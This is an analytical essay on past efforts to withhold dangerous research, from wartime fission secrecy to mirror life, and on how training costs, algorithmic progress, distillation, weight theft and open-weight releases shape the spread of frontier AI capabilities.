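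On 7 April the French team sent *Nature* their estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The journal printed it on 22 April, and physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments. By then the physicists at Columbia had also given up on secrecy, so the first attempt to withhold results had lasted only a few weeks.

The second attempt went much better. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war began in September 1939, but the Americans carried on. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940, then tried to persuade his colleagues one at a time to hold back theirs. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had just found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this,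 but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, sided with Szilard. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper suggesting that reactors could make a new fissile element, later called plutonium.

In June two Berkeley physicists published a step towards that element without seeing its connection to bombs. After protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send his committee all papers on fission before printing them. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. Within a few weeks the committee was censoring the whole field in the United States without government involvement. The government later took over and maintained the secrecy until August 1945, when it published an official history of the bomb days after the attack on Nagasaki.

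Historians disagree about how much this hindered Germany. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the usual account, in which this error made the Germans depend on heavy water from Norway. Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted that supply. Fermi's number would have exposed the error, and Weart thinks publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

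But *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) argues that Bothe was right about the graphite he had, which was unsuitable for a reactor. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), also blamed impurities, in amounts too small for chemists to detect. Secrecy may still have mattered, since the Germans would have learned from the American figure that purer graphite was worth making.

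Peierls also had a more basic explanation, that the Germans overestimated the size of a weapon because they never carefully estimated how much material a fast chain reaction needed. He and Otto Frisch had worked out in Britain in the spring of 1940 that a bomb was feasible, but they did not publish the calculation. If secrecy did hold back a German bomb, withholding that calculation seems a more likely reason than withholding the figure for carbon.

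Secrecy about uranium research gave the Soviet Union a clue that other countries were developing a bomb. The physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the air force, noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing articles on uranium. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that other countries were working on a bomb and wrote to scientists and leaders, including Stalin. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes a similar claim by Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's director, that the lack of any American response to a 1940 Soviet discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

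Censoring journals did not stop Soviet spies from learning about the atomic bomb. By September 1941, a spy in London had confirmed that Britain had decided to build one, according to the Carnegie Corporation's 1995 summary of the historian David Holloway's work. Klaus Fuchs also sent details of the bomb's design from inside the American project. Once the Americans had used the bomb, everyone knew that it worked. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry* dates the renewal of Soviet nuclear research to September 1942 and its promotion to a high-priority industrial effort to the weeks after Hiroshima.

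### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. He postponed the experiment in 1971 after other biologists objected. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much simpler method, which let many more laboratories do such experiments.

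In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other DNA from animal viruses. Berg later wrote that all researchers observed the moratorium, although many disliked it.

The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. James Watson, who had signed the original letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that any recommendations could become law. Most of those present voted to resume work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, such as more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but they still ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder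 of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, after the feared accidents had not happened.

The moratorium gave biologists seven months to agree on rules. It probably did not prevent a disaster, because most of the experiments were much safer than they had feared. It also did not keep any knowledge secret, because the basic method had already been published.

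Several things made the pause easy to keep. Fairly few laboratories had the skills, and their leaders mostly knew each other. These scientists depended on public grants, so they risked losing their funding as well as their reputation if they broke the pause. They could also carry on with most of their other work, and they and their staff would have been the first people infected by anything dangerous they made.

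In 1974 nobody was yet selling a product made with the new methods, but in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, which planned to use them to make drugs. The next year a university team in San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work. NIH's rules did not bind privately funded companies, though most said they would follow them. A general moratorium would have been much harder to arrange in 1978 than in 1974.

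### Cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, once had little competition from universities. Then in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical way to do it the following year.

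In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineers' professional association that publishing or presenting cryptography research could break arms export laws. The agency said he had acted on his own. Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that October, and MIT, after a delay for legal advice, mailed its researchers' paper to the thousands of people who had requested it. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from a professor in Wisconsin. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests.

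The NSA then tried persuasion. From 1981, researchers could send it their papers before publication. Some did, but they didn't have to take its advice, and the field kept growing.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and the agency kept this secret until 1997. Even complete secrecy achieved very little, because academics who knew nothing about the work reinvented the ideas within a few years. They could do this without uranium or a special laboratory.

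By the 1990s the government was mainly trying to control software. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In practice, the only products they could easily sell abroad were those with short keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in about eight days with ordinary university computers. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had meanwhile released a strong encryption program called PGP, which quickly spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case.

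Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. A panel of the appeals court agreed, two to one, in May 1999. In September the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but by then the White House had announced that it would relax most of the controls. The new rules took effect in January 2000, and the larger panel never decided the question.

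Commerce probably did more than the courts to end the controls. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and American companies complained that foreign customers would not buy products they knew were weak. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 cryptographic products made in 35 other countries, so when an American company was refused a licence, the customer often bought from another seller. The new rules were also particularly lenient on ordinary retail software, as the industry had wanted. But the government was also losing in court at the time, so the two pressures are difficult to separate.

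The controls slowed the commercial use of strong encryption, although the government failed to keep the methods secret. For several years, many people outside the United States used browsers with deliberately weak encryption, and some companies sold weak versions at home too, to avoid making two products.

### Bird flu, 2011–12

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Both scientists had NIH funding, and they wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes in it health agencies should look for.

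In December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The editors would consider this if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. But officials had no system for deciding who those scientists were, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta.

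The board abandoned its request after about three months. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended largely by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and then granted it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

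Stopping the experiments was more successful. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. Governments used the time to write new rules on oversight. In 2014 the US government stopped funding a wider group of experiments that might make flu and some coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 resumed funding under a new review system.

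The latest American rules go further. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful in certain ways and could have serious consequences for society. It replaces policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a critic of such research, reads the policy as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Other specialists said in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

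The policy restricts experiments much more than publication. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money for up to five years, whereas journals need only consider reviewing sensitive papers more strictly. The government admits that it would need further legislation to stop privately funded work. The policy also generally does not restrict purely computational research, including the computer-aided design of new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

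### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. The fear is that immune systems would often fail to recognise it and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it.

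In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had seen creating such organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after doing their own analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group asked funders not to support research aimed at creating mirror life and asked scientists to pause it, according to the American immunologists' association (AAI, 2025). They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as long-lasting drugs.

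Szilard had wanted to keep a danger quiet, whereas these scientists published a long warning about mirror bacteria to persuade others not to create them. They could be open because a reader cannot build a mirror bacterium from the warning. They estimated that making one was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

Funders have mostly gone along with calls not to create mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to do so, and a footnote in the 2026 federal policy extends its prohibition to mirror organisms. According to BBC Science Focus, no group is known to be still trying to make them, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019. Even Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who supported risky flu research, now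 conclude that the risks of mirror organisms are too great, as Wain-Hobson (2026) points out with some irritation in *More tedium to call out*.

There is much less agreement about the research that might lead there. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who makes mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others think it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early work that could have medical benefits. Participants at a workshop of the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, discussed how to govern the milestones on the way to a self-sufficient mirror bacterium. But RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

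At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises meetings on mirror life, warned that other kinds of bioscience could bring it closer by accident. Much the same problem arose in June 1940, when the Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium because they did not see where it led. The pause on mirror life has held for nearly two years, but this is weak evidence that it works, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in that time.

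### When withholding bought time

Four conditions seem likely to help withholding succeed: few groups that can do the research, an early stage of research, weak commercial demand, and agreement among the leading researchers. The table splits three of the episodes in two because the attempts in each had different outcomes.

| Attempt | Few groups? | Early enough? | Weak commercial demand? | Leaders agreed? | Result |
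|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Yes | Partly: the release of neutrons was in print | Partly: the French hoped for industrial power | No | Failed within weeks |
| Fission, from 1940 | Yes | Yes, for the results withheld | Yes | Yes | Held in print until 1945, but not against spies |
| Recombinant DNA | Fairly few | Yes for the experiments, no for the method | Yes, at first | Mostly | Seven-month pause |
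| Cryptography, 1970s | Yes, but newcomers could join cheaply | No | Fairly weak | No | Failed |
| Cryptography, 1990s | No | No | No | No | Slowed commercial use until 2000 |
| Bird flu papers | Yes | No: the experiments were finished | Yes | No | Delayed details by about six months |
| Bird flu experiments | Yes | Yes, for further experiments | Yes | Yes | One-year pause |
| Mirror life | Yes | Yes | Yes for organisms, less so for molecules | On organisms, not on earlier steps | No known attempt so far |

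The number of research groups in a field explains less than one might expect about whether withholding works. In 1939 Szilard had to persuade only a handful of laboratories to withhold their results, and he still failed because a single refusal was enough to defeat the plan. A small field also helps little if it can grow quickly. Anyone with enough mathematics could take up cryptography, while building a reactor required tons of very pure material.

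Withholding a result can work even when the field is well advanced, if the result itself has not yet spread. By 1940 newspapers were writing about atomic energy, but only a few people knew how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The bird flu board, by contrast, tried to withhold results that a conference audience had already heard.

Commercial demand clearly made restrictions harder to keep in the 1990s, and it had already made the French reluctant in 1939. But scientists can resist restrictions even when they have nothing to sell. The bird flu researchers wanted to publish because scientists build careers on publications and because they believed the details would help protect people. To address the career concern, Szilard suggested in 1939 or 1940 paying young physicists extra to make up for papers they could not publish. Breit's promise to print withheld papers with their original dates served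 a similar purpose.

Agreement among leaders fits the results best, though this is partly circular, since a voluntary pause is unlikely to last if the people able to break it don't agree to it. The reasons they agreed are more informative. In 1940 the main reason was the war. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the censorship six months earlier. It also helped if the people asking for restraint were giving something up themselves, as Berg and the would-be makers of mirror life did. The NSA, by contrast, was asking other people to be silent about work that could make its own job harder. Szilard had no job and little standing in 1939, and Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

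Agreements to withhold research were easier to maintain when enforcement was simple. Nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*, so Breit needed the cooperation of only a few editors to restrict publication in most of the field. NIH could refuse grants to biologists who ignored its rules. Nobody had similar control over cryptography once programmers could publish finished programs on the internet.

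## Does the cost of frontier AI keep it in few hands?

The expense of frontier AI is enough to keep the leading group small, without anyone having to enforce a limit. A company at the frontier needs huge numbers of advanced chips, the buildings and power to run them, and researchers whom several rich employers want to hire. But expense limits only who can reach the frontier. Any particular level of ability gets cheaper to reach each year, and a company that reaches it later may publish its model's weights.

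### What it costs to lead

The best public estimates of training costs are a few years old, because developers now disclose very little. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million. That figure covers electricity and the part of the chips' useful life that the run used up. Buying the chips outright would have cost around $800 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the model had cost more than $100 million. The cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if that trend continued.

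Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4 took about 21 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train. Its estimates for two models from summer 2025, which it calls speculative, are 66 trillion trillion for GPT-5 and 500 trillion trillion for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It has no estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Using more compute doesn't guarantee the lead, since Grok 4 scored slightly below GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general ability despite using more than seven times as much.

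AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so the final training run is the smaller part of the cost. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more.

A few very large companies own much of the hardware. By the Financial Times's count, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned, after their first-quarter results, to spend a combined $725 billion or so on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their planned spending. Not all of that spending is for AI, and only some of the AI spending is for training, since the same data centres also serve customers.

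Few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on sale, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading designs, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. PodRocket quotes Epoch estimates that give Google about 25% of it, Meta and OpenAI 11% each, and Anthropic 6%, all far more than any Chinese developer has. Google uses some of its share to serve customers, including rival developers.

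Epoch's newsletter considers three ways a clever company might make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. A method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and most don't. A shortage of compute pushes small developers towards risky ideas for saving it, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has produced several good ones. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some inventions help more in larger training runs. Rich companies can also hire the inventors. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

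Epoch concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, but it admits that the evidence is thin and that another breakthrough could change this. Money may not help a follower that cannot buy the best chips. In August 2025, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Chinese-made processors.

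### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, illustrates the falling cost of a fixed capability with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb in which the amount of uranium needed for a small weapon shrinks every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She notes that an AI capability that requires a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

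Better algorithms, which here include model design, training procedure and choice of data, are one reason the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, beat GPT-4's original score on Epoch AI's index by about seven points with roughly a sixth of the compute. That is a little under a threefold saving in compute each year, and the true saving was larger because DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model.

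Cheaper hardware adds to this. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos (2023) found in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* that the computing speed per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. Distillation is the third cause, and unlike the other two, it depends on somebody else having already paid for a better model.

### Three estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers disagree widely about how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, partly because they measure different things.

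The lowest of three well-known estimates is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted text, and fitted equations to separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of later dates. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months, or roughly 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Predicting text is only a rough guide to whether a model can do useful work, and the data stop before the reasoning models of late 2024, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

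*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues, gives an estimate of around 6x. It combines many tests into a single scale, the approach behind Epoch's index, and compares the compute that earlier and later models needed for similar scores. Test scores are closer to what people want from a model, but developers tune their models to pass well-known tests, and many of the compute figures are guesses by outsiders.

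The highest figures, 16x to 60x, are for catching up. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tentatively estimates how quickly later, smaller training runs matched abilities that some model had already reached. This rate can be much higher than the others without contradicting them. The first model to reach a level often uses far more compute than necessary, because its developer is aiming higher or doesn't yet know a more efficient method. Followers can distil, and the comparison selects the most efficient of them. That is arguably the right comparison for a fixed capability, since the cheapest competent follower is enough to spread it.

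Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears. The cost must fall a thousandfold to reach $100,000. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes ln(1,000) ÷ ln(*r*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time to reach $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | $33 million | $11 million | 6.3 years |
| 6x | $17 million | $2.8 million | 3.9 years |
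| 16x | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 2.5 years |
| 60x | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 1.7 years |

A government might plan on having most of a decade if it believed the first row, but less than two years if it believed the last. But even at 3x, the cost drops to $11 million within two years, which many companies and every sizeable state can afford.

The example leaves out several things, and they don't all point the same way:

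- Cheaper chips. Adding the hardware trend to the 3x rate shortens 6.3 years to about 4.8.
- Experiments, failed runs, data and salaries. These can cost more than the final run, and a newcomer who has never trained a large model will waste more.
- Scale. Some improvements work best in very large runs, so a small developer may not get the full average gain.
- A floor. Nobody has shown that a constant rate can continue over a thousandfold reduction, especially for a model that must do many things well.
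- Chips that a buyer can't get at any price, or has to smuggle.
- Released weights. If one follower spends $10 million and publishes the result, the training cost for everyone else falls to zero that day.

The free release of models by richer developers probably matters most, because a small group can then use a model without having to train it.

### The price of use

A user of a finished model pays for the chips that run it, or pays somebody else to run it. These prices have fallen faster than training costs have, by most estimates. Epoch researchers found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. Smaller models, better software and price wars all contribute to the drop, so the figure doesn't measure progress in training.

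The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared some recent prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far through the attack, so this comparison overstates its price advantage. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro $0.28.

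Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a more worrying case, in which Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Z.ai probably spent millions of dollars training GLM-5.3, but an attacker with $1,000 doesn't have to pay for that. In 2025 Epoch also found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

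A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per result, because models write more and fail more often on harder problems. A model from a developer behind the frontier may also be cheap to use for the tasks it can do, but unable to finish the hardest step no matter how much the user spends.

### Distillation

To distil a closed model, a developer trying to catch up sends it a great many questions, often through thousands of accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. The answers are more useful for training if they include the closed model's reasoning steps.

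Training a model on a stronger model's answers takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens were enough to pass on much of the ability of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. After training on R1's answers, a model about as large as the part of R1 active at any one time scored 72.6%, while one with only 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 28.9%. On an easier mathematics test, the small model scored 83.9%, against R1's 97.3%. So a small model can hold a narrow skill, but it holds a broad set of skills much less well.

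Epoch's best guess is that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, which is less than the tenfold gap. Epoch acknowledges in the newsletter that the evidence is poor. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use, and a developer still needs large-scale trial-and-error training for strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch estimates that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens. By September the total had reached nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected campaigns, which Anthropic attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times'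 *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

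Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to its architecture. Beijing has called the accusations baseless and the threat of sanctions "technological bullying", according to ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected*. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to questions about the delay to its next model.

Some outsiders partly support Moonshot. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that distillation contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree" and credits competent work on data, algorithms and scale. ABP Live quoted Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who also stressed talent and resources. But Reuters journalists examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese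 developers do train on the answers of American models. The Ukrainian site GSMinfo mentions that investigation in *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

These claims are mostly compatible. Anthropic can count suspicious exchanges, but outsiders can't check how it attributed them, and a count doesn't show how much a follower's model improved. Moonshot's denial concerns the cause of K3's performance and doesn't address whether anyone at the company collected Claude's answers.

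Perhaps the best evidence that distillation matters is the delay to GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next flagship, which the company had planned to release in November 2026. A source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. American developers now look for suspicious patterns of use, block accounts and hide more of their models' reasoning. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, expects these defences mainly to slow interim releases. He told VOA that such releases rely on later training, in which a finished base model learns specific tasks (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Flagships need large new base models, for which compute is the tighter limit.

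The defences are weak because the seller has to give customers useful answers. A follower can imitate ordinary customers, buy through other companies, or switch to another seller. GSMinfo, citing Reuters, says that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta once OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use. One careful company can therefore protect little by itself if its rivals sell something nearly as good. Withholding the strongest model from most customers would work better, but the company would give up most of the sales.

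### Theft and departing staff

Stealing the weights gets a follower the whole model instead of an imitation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who attack many targets and take what they can.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The most capable states, in their routine operations.
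5. The same states when the weights are a top priority.

RAND counted 38 ways to get at the weights, including bribing or coercing employees and breaking into computers. It judged that the fifth level of security was not yet possible and that companies would need help from governments to reach it. Security also costs money, and it slows a company's research because many engineers and machines need access to the weights. Part of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

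The publicly known cases are less dramatic than state theft. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with Chinese start-ups. Neither case involved the weights of a closed frontier model. No theft of such weights is publicly known, though a successful spy would try to keep it secret.

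Staff also take knowledge with them when they legally move to another company. For example, researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a much smaller French developer. California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that ban employees from joining a competitor. Epoch AI doubts that this movement favours developers that are behind very much. People also move to the companies with the most compute, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

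Sometimes the most valuable information is that a method works. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute. But even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving in that time.

### How far behind are the followers?

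Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the record holder was not clearly better. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and considered the record holder not clearly better if the open-weight model won in at least 5% of them. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

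Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of eight. It reports elsewhere that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take almost seven months. The lag on this index is therefore between four and seven months, depending on how readily one counts a near tie as catching up.

Even seven months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch can't score a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

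Chinese models and open-weight models overlap heavily but are not the same group. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* reports an average lag since 2023, while the comparable figure for open-weight models, up to October 2025, was only about three months. American companies released some of the best open-weight models early in that period, and some Chinese models are closed.

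A general index may be the wrong measure for a fixed dangerous capability, so governments have tested hacking directly. AISI used a set of longer simulated attacks on networks and 70 short tasks, which ranged from work suited to a data analyst to work requiring over ten years of security experience. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

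AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its results probably slightly understate their abilities. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a similar result. It rated GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from February 2026 on hacking, and with one from December 2025 overall.

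| Measurement | Who follows whom | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight behind the best model | General ability, 2023–25 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | General ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese behind American | General ability | 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Two open-weight models behind closed | Hacking | 4–7 months |
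| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | One open-weight model behind American | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 behind closed | Hacking | 6–7 months |

A lag in months measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, so it can be short even when the leader is now far ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates this with GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That matched an OpenAI model 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's best model already had 60. CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it matched a closed American model only four months older.

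A single test can make a model look much stronger or weaker than it is. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a test of finding known software flaws. Epoch's broader hacking index put the model six to seven months behind. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability in July. But when AISI and CAISI tested whether it could turn software flaws into working attacks, The Decoder reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

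### Is the lag growing?

In November 2026 several reports suggested that Chinese developers were falling further behind. The largest figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which says that the lag of three to six months could grow to as much as nine if defences against distillation slow Chinese developers further. The article also cites Artificial Analysis's index, where the best Chinese model then scored 47 and the best American one 65, but it notes that the company had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt the Chinese models. It describes Epoch's six-to-seven-month result as a gap in general intelligence, although Epoch had measured hacking.

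The evidence of delays is more concrete, but it comes from unnamed sources. Z.ai might not release GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, partly because new American rules limit its access to chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot rents most of its computing power abroad. If it loses all of it, the company expects the usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more, according to The Business Times. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027.

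Slower releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. A follower is closest to the frontier on release day and then falls further behind until its next model. The Korea Times noted that Kimi K3 ranked third in July but ninth by mid-September. If the frontier advances steadily, a developer that releases every six months is on average three months further behind than on release day, and one that releases every 12 months is six months further behind. Moving from six-month to 12-month releases would therefore add three months to a lag of three to six months. This calculation is for a single developer, and if several followers release at different times, as in China, the best of them at any moment would fall behind by less.

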